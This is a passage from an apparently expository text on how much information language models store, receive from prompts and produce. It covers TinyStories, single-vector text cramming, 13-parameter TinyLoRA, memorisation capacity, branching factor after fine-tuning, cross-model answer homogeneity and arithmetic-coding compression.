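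In 2023, language models with about 125 million parameters rarely wrote more than a few words of consistent English, even after long training on web text. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English was too hard for such models or whether their training text covered too much. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To vary the stories, they asked for each to include a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from a list of about 1,500 words, and sometimes a plot twist or a bad ending. They then trained small models only on these stories.

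GPT-4 graded the models' completions of about 50 story openings as if a pupil had written them. The table shows some of the marks out of 10. Width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. The three narrowest models have about 1, 2.5 and 8.3 million parameters.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 8 layers | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
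| Width 128, 8 layers | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| Width 256, 8 layers | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| Width 768, 1 layer | 7.35 | 7.25 | 6.00 |
| GPT-2 with 774 million parameters | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

As the models shrink, consistency declines the most. In one story opening, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder, the ladder falls, and she is stuck at the top when a park ranger shouts to her. In the smallest model's continuation, Lucy smiles and says "I'm going to help!", and they go to the park. In the 2.5-million-parameter model's continuation, the ranger rescues Lucy, but by helping her "get out of the ladder". Both continuations are mostly grammatical.

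Knowledge of facts seems to depend more on a model's width, and keeping track of the context more on its depth, as Eldan and Li conclude. A model with a single layer and 21 million parameters correctly wrote that a tired girl went to bed. But when a girl called Jane asked Alice and Jack for their names, it had Jack reply "I'm Jane". A four-layer model with 33 million parameters got both right.

These models' grades are probably too high, because GPT-4 was grading imitations of stories that it and GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-2 had no special training on such stories, so its low grades don't show that it was worse in general. The training text was also large: the part that Das and colleagues used for their tree-grams contains 529 million tokens. Still, the result fits both the prediction that coherence survives first in narrow kinds of text and the world-model view that a model needs enough capacity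 to track who is where. The statistical view describes the smallest models well, but it doesn't explain as well how an 8-million-parameter model stays mostly consistent over several paragraphs.

Later work suggests that coherence improves gradually, with no sharp threshold. *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) compares tiny models that write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Given the prompt "HAMLET:", a linear model produced scrambled letters and a simple neural network produced strings that resembled words. Models with attention added speakers' names and line breaks, and a transformer produced the most coherent text. The samples improved as the models' prediction error fell. Das and colleagues also got more coherent stories from tree-grams by adding capacity without lengthening the window. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation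 with SimpleStories* (2025) offers a successor to TinyStories with more varied grammar, which is harder to predict.

### A thousand tokens from one trained vector

A language model first converts each token into a vector, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) asked how much text a model could produce from one vector that did not have to match any real token.

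Each search started with a random vector placed in front of the target text. An optimiser worked out how a small change to each of the vector's 4,096 numbers would affect the model's total surprisal on the text, then adjusted them all slightly to lower it. It repeated this up to 5,000 times without changing the model's weights. Every text needs its own vector, and finding one for a long text can take 10 to 20 minutes on a data-centre chip.

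With one such vector, Llama 3.1 8B correctly predicted at least 99 per cent of the tokens in book passages of up to 1,568 tokens. For random words the limit was 792 tokens. Book passages can be longer because the model can already predict much of ordinary English. Measured in bits, the limits were similar. The vector lowered the surprisal of book passages by about 4,870 bits, of fan fiction newer than the model by 4,770, and of random words by 4,540. The vector can recover a whole text if the text's total surprisal is below the model's limit. If the surprisal is higher, the vector still removes a roughly constant number of bits.

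The vector takes the place of one token, but at 16 bits per number it occupies 65,536 bits, which Kuratov and colleagues calculate is somewhat more than the plain text takes up. Arithmetic coding with a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, compresses the same kind of text nearly sevenfold. The vector conveys only about 7 per cent of the bits it could hold, partly because many different vectors produce the same text. Computing the vector also requires already having the text.

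The 99 per cent figure can also overstate how well the model reproduces text unaided, because the test gave it the correct earlier tokens at every step. In normal use, a wrong token becomes part of the context and can cause errors in everything after it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the few errors were mostly in the first two tokens. At 1,568 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B got 99.96 per cent right when given the correct context but only 40 per cent when it generated the text alone. The researchers then lengthened the target one token at a time, continuing only while the model could reproduce all of it unaided. This gave exact copies averaging 1,438 tokens, so the original finding largely holds.

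Tarasov and colleagues also tested whether the model can use such a vector as a summary. They placed it before the original text of multiple-choice questions about how a passage continues. Llama's accuracy dropped from 62 to 41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On exam questions that required a written answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, though a random vector did little harm. When they stopped the model from attending to the vector in its first few layers, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The vector seems to steer the model towards one exact output and prevent it from doing anything else with the passage.

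A language model can reproduce a text in a single pass, rather than one token at a time. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) trained two vectors and gave the model one copy of the first followed by many copies of the second. Llama 3.1 8B then reproduced passages of up to 724 tokens with at least 99 per cent of the tokens correct. A smaller Llama given only one vector, repeated, failed on texts of two tokens. Passages that a model had written were no easier to reproduce than other natural text, so the method seems to make limited use of the model's ability to predict text.

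*On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) proposes training a separate model to predict these vectors from earlier text, so that the two models together could write something new. The separate model would have to do much of the composing. In the existing experiments, the output is coherent because the vectors were optimised to reproduce a passage someone had already written. These experiments show how precisely an input can control a model, but not that a model can compose a coherent text from very little information.

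### Thirteen trained parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made a model better at mathematics by training only 13 numbers. These take up 26 bytes, enough to store the sentence "Show every step carefully."

Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves each table of weights W in place and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The tables U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns in W, and each P is a fixed table of random numbers. Training adjusts only the multipliers v, which many parts of the network share. So 13 multipliers can alter billions of weights, but only in 13 directions set before training.

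The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The table shows results, as percentages, for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct after training on hard mathematics problems. AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students.

| Parameters trained | GSM8K, school problems | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
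|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the gain from training all of them, and training 196 achieved 87 per cent. The first and last rows come from an earlier paper, so differences in testing may account for some of the gain. The best-known result, 91 per cent on GSM8K after training on its practice problems, is harder to interpret because the untrained model's score is 76 per cent in the text but 88.2 per cent in the table. The improvement could be about 15 points or about 3.

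Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the small size to how little information the rewards contain. If the model makes k attempts at a problem and each is marked right or wrong, the marks carry at most k bits. They carry less when the result is predictable, so if a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, each mark carries only 0.47 bits. In the GSM8K runs, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems on each of three passes, so the marks carried at most 90,000 bits. The attempts are much longer than the marks, but the model writes them itself, so they add no outside information.

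In supervised training, by contrast, the model learns to imitate a worked solution token by token. The training signal doesn't separate tokens that matter to the method from those that are just one writer's phrasing, so the model has to absorb both. With 13 parameters, supervised training reached 83 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 91 per cent for reinforcement learning. The gap fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two methods also differ in whose solutions the model learns from.

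The 26-byte update almost certainly selects an existing skill more than it adds a new one. It can hold at most 208 bits, so nearly all the information the model uses to do algebra must already be in its other weights. The researchers suggest that training mainly changes the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs some initial success, because if every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same mark and the model learns nothing from them. Larger models needed smaller updates, as one would expect if they had more skills to select from. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, perhaps because Qwen's earlier training data included similar problems.

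That conclusion doesn't extend to all reinforcement learning. In a long training run, the model receives many more marks and can store what it learns in billions of weights, and each round can build on successes that the previous round made more common. Even in this paper, training 196 parameters of Qwen2.5 7B Math, a version specialised in mathematics, achieved only 29 per cent of the average gain from full training. The experiments also covered only mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers.

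### Bits stored per parameter

Each parameter in a language model usually takes up 16 or 32 bits of memory, but training can't use all of those bits to store information. Researchers measure how many it does use by training models on random data, because they know exactly how much information the data contains and the model can't infer any part of it from the rest.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people and picked each one's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. Picking one of 67,200 birth dates gives 16 bits, and picking one of 200 cities gives 7.6. With the other choices and a random pronoun, each person comes to about 48 bits, not counting the name. The researchers trained models on short biographies containing these facts, then used how well each model predicted the facts to calculate the least information it must have stored.

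Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and GPT-2 models stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored only a twentieth as much about useful facts that appeared 100 times as they did without the junk. Marking the useful passages with a special token raised this to half.

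Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. If a trained model can encode one of its training sequences in 104 bits, it has memorised the other 600 bits. The researchers added up these savings over the whole dataset and kept enlarging it until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold roughly 5,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

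The two figures differ partly because Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues count every bit saved on data with nothing else to learn, and they trained their models for longer. At their settings, a model filled exactly to capacity would have seen each sequence thousands of times or more. Both figures depend on how well training works, so a model trained with a better method might store more.

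Other methods give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for transformers that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies small sets of weights added to an existing model and finds at least 2 bits per added parameter in one case, not counting sequences that the model had only partly learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the likely range for language models, which is reasonable as a rough guide but not as a fixed value.

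### A short prompt and eight billion parameters

Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one token carries at most 17 bits and a 20-token prompt at most about 340. An ordinary English prompt of that length would carry closer to 100 bits, at Shannon's rate of one bit per character. The model's weights could store 16 to 29 billion bits at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 50 to 85 million times the prompt's maximum.

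A 340-bit prompt is too short to contain the dates and inventors in a history of the umbrella, but the model's weights have ample room for them. The prompt can still have a large effect because 340 bits are enough to pick out one request from 2³⁴⁰. Rinberg and colleagues use even fewer bits, conveying answers in about ten.

The same weights serve every prompt, and a single answer draws on a tiny part of what they store, so the ratio doesn't mean that the weights contribute 50 million times as much to an answer as the prompt does. Nobody has measured how many bits Llama's weights store. The figures are capacities measured on artificial data, and the higher one comes from models with at most about 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 8 billion is a long extrapolation.

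Even at only 2 bits per token, the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1's training text come to 30 trillion bits, about a thousand times the higher estimate of what the weights can hold. The model can't have memorised most of this text, so it must rely largely on regularities that many texts share. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that their small models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to get better at predicting new ones.

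## How many bits a generated text contains

Once the model and prompt are fixed, outputs differ only because of the sampler's random draws. If the prompt asks for a history of the umbrella, those draws add little information when the model would write nearly the same text every time, and about 40 bits when it could write any of a trillion different texts with equal probability. To measure this, researchers treat the output as a random draw and estimate how many texts the model is likely to write.

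### The branching factor

All the texts a model might write from one prompt form a tree, with a fork at every token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, replace this irregular tree with a regular one that has the same total entropy and the same number of equally likely branches at every fork. That number is the branching factor. For a prompt x and an output Y of N tokens, with entropy in bits, it is

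B = 2^(H(Y|x) / N)

The entropy per token is therefore log₂ B, where B is the branching factor. A branching factor of 12 gives 3.6 bits per token, and one of 1.2 gives 0.26 bits. At 1.2, most tokens are nearly forced, with an occasional real choice. Over 100 tokens, a branching factor of 12 gives about 10¹⁰⁸ texts, while 1.2 gives about 80 million.

Nobody can follow every branch, so Yang and colleagues sample 50 outputs per prompt and average the entropy at each step along them. For long outputs they use the average surprisal of the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer. They sample at a temperature of 1 from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches 0.9. Their estimates are somewhat low because 50 samples miss many rare branches. The values also depend on how a tokenizer splits words, so the safest comparison is between a base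 model and a fine-tuned version of the same model.

The branching factor is an average, so it doesn't show how the number of options varies from word to word. Suppose one model has two options for the first word and then two for the second, while another has four options for the first word and then only one for the second. Both can produce four texts and have a branching factor of 2, but the second model's text is fixed once the first word is chosen.

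### How fine-tuning narrows the choices

Yang and colleagues mainly compared base and fine-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The tasks were exam questions, news articles, stories, writing that had to avoid banned words, and continuing a string of random characters. Fine-tuning typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its former value. At the start of an output, it could fall tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Fine-tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

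More than one stage of fine-tuning contributes to the fall in branching factor. In OLMo 2 7B, training on example answers lowered it by 42.3 per cent and training on preferences lowered it by 20.5 per cent. In the 13B version, preference training had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for training on example answers.

The gap also depends on the sampling settings. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.35 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 1.31 for the fine-tuned version. Lowering the temperature had already removed most of the base model's extra choices.

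Sampling settings should matter less when fewer branches are available, and for large models they do. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped excluding unlikely tokens, the base Llama 3 70B's accuracy on science questions fell from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, while the fine-tuned version's fell only from 78.5 to 75.9. The smaller fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B dropped more, from 63.0 to 50.5.

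In both kinds of model, the branching factor usually keeps falling as the text goes on. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may be following a plan, but the decline is weak evidence of this because they also found it after prompts of random characters. When they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones, the branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued. They conclude that the branching factor falls as more of a model's own text becomes its input, and that fine-tuning sets how low it starts and how fast it falls.

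Surprising news can widen a model's choices again. In one scenario, a model directs a robot carrying a fragile package down a corridor. The model tends to have more plausible next steps after a message that a cart is blocking the corridor than after a report of normal progress. The effect is smaller in heavily fine-tuned models.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), however, cites a 2020 finding that the entropy of each step rises as a model writes, and attributes such drift to errors that build up in the text. Yang and colleagues exclude unlikely tokens, which should prevent many of those errors, so both results may be correct for their own settings.

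To see how fine-tuning narrows the choices, Yang and colleagues had the base Llama 3 70B write most of each answer. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller fine-tuned Llama 3 8B supplied one word. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly, though more slowly on exam questions. Yang and colleagues infer that the base model can already produce such predictable text, and that fine-tuning steers it there with stock openings such as "Sure". Similarly, training in the 13-parameter experiment seemed to select an existing skill. However, the small model supplied words where the base model was uncertain, so the branching factor may have fallen partly because the base model skipped its most uncertain choices.

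### Counting length as well as content

Fine-tuned models often write longer texts than base models, which complicates comparisons of their variety. The share of distinct words falls as a text grows, because writers reuse a limited vocabulary, so a long answer can look repetitive just because it is long. The branching factor divides by length, so it doesn't show whether a model makes ten uncertain choices or a thousand.

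Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, therefore measure the whole tree. They treat the marker that ends a text as one more possible token, add up the entropy of every step until the model produces it, and average the total over many outputs. They call the result Canopy Entropy and prove that it equals the joint entropy of the text's length N and its content Y, given the prompt X:

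H(N, Y | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the text's length, and the second is the uncertainty about its content once the length is known. A finished text determines its own length, so Canopy Entropy equals H(Y|X), the part of an output's information that comes from the sampler.

Cheng and colleagues took 100 prompts for each of four tasks and sampled 100 outputs per prompt, drawing each token from the 100 most likely at a temperature of 1. The table gives their results for three of the tasks, with the totals converted to bits.

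| Task and model | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, fine-tuned | Total bits, base | Total bits, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 1.23 | 1.16 | 80 | 58 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.31 | 1.51 | 661 | 156 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 3 12B | 4.98 | 1.15 | 703 | 82 |
| Coding, Qwen3 8B | 2.08 | 1.21 | 299 | 117 |
| Coding, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.96 | 1.27 | 470 | 182 |
| Coding, Gemma 3 12B | 3.24 | 1.04 | 710 | 23 |
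| Stories, Qwen3 8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 642 | 655 |
| Stories, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,904 | 680 |
| Stories, Gemma 3 12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 998 | 1,287 |

The branching factor fell in every case, including the fourth task, sentence completion. The total also fell, except for the stories by Gemma and Qwen. It rose 29 per cent for Gemma's stories, and the small rise for Qwen's is within the margin of error. The published averages imply that the entropy per token in Gemma's stories fell from 3.0 bits to about 1.2, but the total rose because the stories grew from about 330 tokens to 1,120. Base models often treated the request for a story as a short passage to continue, which helps explain their short outputs.

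When the fine-tuned Gemma writes a program, random sampling adds only about 23 bits of information, less than half of what a ten-word prompt can carry at Shannon's rate of one bit per character. In a story, sampling adds more than a thousand bits, far more than a short prompt could carry.

### Does the remaining uncertainty affect the meaning?

Yang and colleagues link the fall in entropy to more uniform writing. Cheng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reorganises the uncertainty so that more of the remaining uncertainty affects the meaning.

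Among a base model's answers to the same prompt, the longer ones usually have less entropy per token. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between length and entropy per token in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. For Qwen's programs, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the longer answers stay informative. That may be right, but a model that goes wrong partway through a program could also write more, with higher entropy per token.

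The remaining evidence comes from comparing entropy with differences in meaning. Cheng and colleagues converted every output to a vector and measured the distance between outputs for the same prompt. They fitted a statistical model that predicts this distance from the entropy per token, controlling for length, task, prompt and model family. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for fine-tuned ones, so a given rise in entropy went with a much larger rise in variety of meaning in fine-tuned models than in base models.

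With a steeper slope, fine-tuned models' variety rises faster as entropy rises but also falls faster as entropy falls, so the slope alone doesn't make them more varied. The same analysis found that they produce less variety than base models at average entropy. Leaving the length terms aside, its coefficients imply that a fine-tuned model overtakes a base model only when its entropy is about a quarter of a standard deviation above the overall average, and the fine-tuned models' averages all appear to be below that point. The slopes might also differ because the two kinds of model cover different ranges of entropy. If variety rises quickly at low entropy and then levels off, models with low entropy will show the steeper slope whatever their training.

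Both papers find that fine-tuning lowers uncertainty per token, and that it usually lowers total uncertainty for tasks with a right answer. They disagree about how this affects content, and the branching factor can't resolve the disagreement because it doesn't measure differences in meaning. A model that chooses between two synonyms at every step can produce many texts with the same meaning, whereas a single choice between two equally likely outcomes, such as whether the hero dies, adds only one bit but changes the meaning.

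### Model text and human text

Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, compared essays by 18 models with a collection of American English and reported entropies of 1.255 bits per word for speech, 0.716 for human writing and 0.574 to 0.618 for the models. These figures are not enough to conclude that models write with about a fifth less information than people.

The unit, bits per word, is almost certainly wrong. At Shannon's rate, an English word carries five or six bits, so 0.716 bits per word would be far below even his lower bound. Scharringhausen's calculation uses an alphabet of about 45 letters, digits and other characters, which suggests that the results are in bits per character.

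The estimates are unreliable even in that unit. They come from fitting a curve to results for contexts of at most six characters and extending it to infinite length. There are about 8 billion possible six-character strings from such an alphabet, but the human writing contains only roughly 65 million characters. Many contexts therefore look perfectly predictable because they occur only once, with one continuation. Scharringhausen acknowledges this problem. It is clearest at a temperature of 1.5, where the text should be most random but the fitted entropy was below zero, which is impossible. One of the two samples at that temperature was very small, but the other had 10.6 million words, nearly as many as the human writing.

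The texts also differ in subject. The models wrote about roughly 1,070 topics, including 201 countries, their capitals and 251 kinds of European apple, and each topic recurred for every model and temperature. The human texts cover many genres. They would also be repetitive if a thousand people had written about the same topics.

Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, controls for length and looks at repetition within a text. In the word "banana", the two-letter blocks are "ba", "an", "na", "an" and "na", so two of the five are repeats. Counting repeats for longer and longer blocks shows how much a text reuses its own wording. From these counts Tanaka-Ishii estimates how the number of distinguishable blocks, S, grows with their length m. One of the two formulas fitted to the results is

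log₂ S ∝ m^β

where a larger β means that the variety of blocks grows faster.

The samples were 100 long stories from each of four OpenAI models and, for each set, 100 texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books. The average β of the human texts was about the same whether they had 35,000 characters or 600,000. The average for the models' stories rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and was well above the human level for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. β also varied less among the models' stories than among the human texts.

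This is good evidence that the models organise repetition differently from the authors in the sample. It isn't evidence that the models' texts contain fewer bits, because the study doesn't estimate entropy per character, and a higher β on its own would suggest that variety grows faster. Tanaka-Ishii thinks human writers refer back to earlier material and recombine it more than models do. Old novels may also differ from modern stories in this way, whether a person or a model writes them.

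Token probabilities allow a rougher comparison. Llama 3.3 70B needed 3.7 bits per token to encode stories that people had posted on Reddit. Cheng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write its own stories, which averaged 3.0 bits per token for the base model and 1.6 for the fine-tuned one. The prompts and models differ, 3.7 bits is an upper bound, and Cheng and colleagues included only the top 100 tokens. Even so, the base model's figure is fairly close to the human one, and the fine-tuned model's is less than half of it. At 1,300 tokens, a thousand-word story would contain about 4,800 bits at the human rate and 2,100 at the fine-tuned model's rate.

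### Different models, same answers

Asking more models would add less variety than a user might hope, according to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). A low branching factor does not by itself imply this, because it describes one model, and several models could each be predictable and still write different things.

Researchers chose 100 questions with no single right answer from real ChatGPT conversations and collected 50 answers to each question from each of 25 models. They converted the answers to vectors and scored how similar each pair was, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79 per cent of the combinations of model and question. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced "Empower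 Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", word for word. But the overlap was not limited to Qwen models, as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their descriptions of a phone case.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing what varied answers would score. Random pairs of answers score only 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs come from different questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but some remains unexplained, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

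Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, it appeared in 85.1 per cent, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. This number is calculated like the branching factor, but over ideas instead of tokens, so the choice of metaphor carried only about 0.9 bits. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

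Scores based on vectors also match human judgments only roughly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models on 279 questions and found that the models' answers tend to share meanings but differ in wording. Across 90 pairs of answers, vector similarity correlated at only 0.42 with human ratings of similarity in meaning. BLEU, an old measure that counts shared word sequences, did better at 0.54. The weak correlation is also a reason to be cautious about Cheng and colleagues' variety scores.

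People repeat one another too, so the similarity between models' answers should be compared with the similarity between people's. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) does this across several languages. Of 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers more alike than those of different people. The eight exceptions all involved two very small models whose answers looked varied because their text became incoherent outside English. The human sample is small, with about three people per prompt.

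Other studies also find that models vary less than people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for the structure of the answers. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models and people rated emotions from 1 to 6, and people used more of the scale for every type of emotion and every culture in the study. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent, though few of these studies show how large the difference is.

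### Justified certainty and lost variety

A model that always gives Canberra as the capital of Australia has very low entropy, which is appropriate because the question has one correct answer. A model that always compares time to a river may have equally low entropy, although many other comparisons would be just as good. Distinguishing these cases requires information from outside the model's output.

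Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions from 54 to 63 per cent at the usual settings, so at least some of its greater certainty was justified. But fine-tuning reduced the branching factor most on the random strings, by a factor of up to ten, even though nothing about a random string determines how it should continue. A fine-tuned model may have a stock reply to gibberish, which would be sensible behaviour but would not mean that it knows how the string continues.

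Where many answers are acceptable, a model's entropy can be compared with its average surprisal on real examples. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* calls a model calibrated if the two are equal. Suppose a model simulating a fair coin says "heads" 95 per cent of the time. Its own outputs have an entropy of 0.29 bits per flip, but its surprisal on real flips averages 2.2 bits, because half of them are tails, to which it gives only a 5 per cent chance. The gap shows that the model's outputs vary less than real flips do. If a model reliably names the capital of Australia, both numbers are close to zero for that question. But a model can be calibrated in this sense and still be wrong. If the true answer is always A and the model gives A and B equal chances, both numbers are 1 bit.

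Counting meanings instead of tokens also helps. Yang and colleagues cite semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same and taking the entropy of the groups. For a question about the capital of Australia, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" fall into one group, so a model that alternates between them has a semantic entropy of zero. If half the answers are Sydney instead, the entropy is 1 bit, which is a useful warning that the model may be wrong. A model that always outputs Sydney also scores zero, so the method can't replace checking answers against a key.

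Changing the request can reveal whether a model has other answers available. A request for originality should move a model away from the river but not from Canberra. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five such rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective ones, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The models had some alternatives available, but the new requests changed their wording more clearly than their ideas.

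None of this shows how varied the answers should be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, dating back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that favours it may be reproducing a human habit. Only a large set of human answers to the same prompts could show whether it is. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some from paid online participants in a small pilot, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

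## How few bits are needed to pass an answer on

Given the prompt, a program written by the fine-tuned Gemma has only about 23 bits of uncertainty. A receiver with the same model and prompt should therefore be able to reconstruct it exactly from a message of about that size, while a receiver without the model would need the whole program. The size of the message also depends on whether the receiver needs the exact wording or just a correct answer.

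### Arithmetic coding

Suppose someone asks where the cat is, and the reply is "On the roof". Arithmetic coding turns this reply into binary digits, using a model that the sender and the receiver share. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. The probabilities in the table are invented.

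| Step | Possible tokens | Actual token | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 0.3, On 0.5, Under 0.2 | On | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 2 | the 0.8, my 0.2 | the | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 3 | sofa 0.5, bed 0.4, roof 0.1 | roof | 0.66 to 0.70 |

The last interval is 0.04 wide, which is the probability of the whole reply (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1), so the reply has a surprisal of 4.6 bits. The sender then looks for the shortest string of binary digits that picks out only numbers inside this interval. Here that string is 101011, because every binary fraction beginning 0.101011 lies between 0.671 and 0.688. The receiver's copy of the model produces the same divisions, so the receiver can see that the number falls in the part for "On", then "the", then "roof". A real coder also has to encode where the text ends.

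*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) states that the code for a text is at most two bits longer than the text's surprisal, however long the text is. For example, "On the sofa" has a probability of 0.2 and needs only three binary digits, 011.

"On the roof" takes 88 bits when stored as ordinary text at eight bits per character. If the sender and receiver both knew that the cat had just climbed a ladder, so their model gave "roof" a probability of 0.9, the surprisal would fall to 1.5 bits. But both sides must use the same probabilities. If the receiver's model gave "In" a probability of 0.7, the same digits would decode to a sentence beginning with "In". Rinberg and colleagues warn that even rounding differences between two computers can cause such errors, and one wrong token changes the context for all the later ones.

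### Counting the model as part of the message

Delétang and colleagues used several models with arithmetic coding to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia, as well as images. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column includes the model's weights in the compressed size. Gzip is a standard compression program that uses no trained model.

| Compressor | Images | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, with the model included |
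|---|---|---|---|
| Gzip | 70.7 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 215.8 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.4 | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 48.0 | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

The usual compression ratio cited for language models, about 0.1, comes from results like those in the Wikipedia column and assumes that the receiver already has the model. A receiver who had to download Chinchilla first would need 140 times as much data as the original text, so sending the model saves data only if the receiver expects terabytes of text. The small transformer beats gzip on Wikipedia even with its weights included, but it was trained only on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file. It more than doubles the size of the images, so sharing a model trained on a different kind of data can be worse than sharing no model.

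### Adapted models and shorter rewrites

Chatbots' replies should be easier to compress than Wikipedia, since fine-tuned models have fewer likely next tokens to choose from. Rinberg and colleagues used this by adapting the compressor to the conversation's topic. They sorted a large collection of real chatbot conversations by topic and trained a small set of extra weights for Mistral 7B on each of ten topics. When the weights matched the conversation's topic, the compression ratio fell from 0.18 to 0.09, or from about 2.7 bits per token to 1.4. Weights trained on the wrong topic still lowered the ratio to 0.13, so more than half of the gain seems to come from features that chatbot conversations share. On Wikipedia, similar training reduced the compressed size by only 16 per cent.

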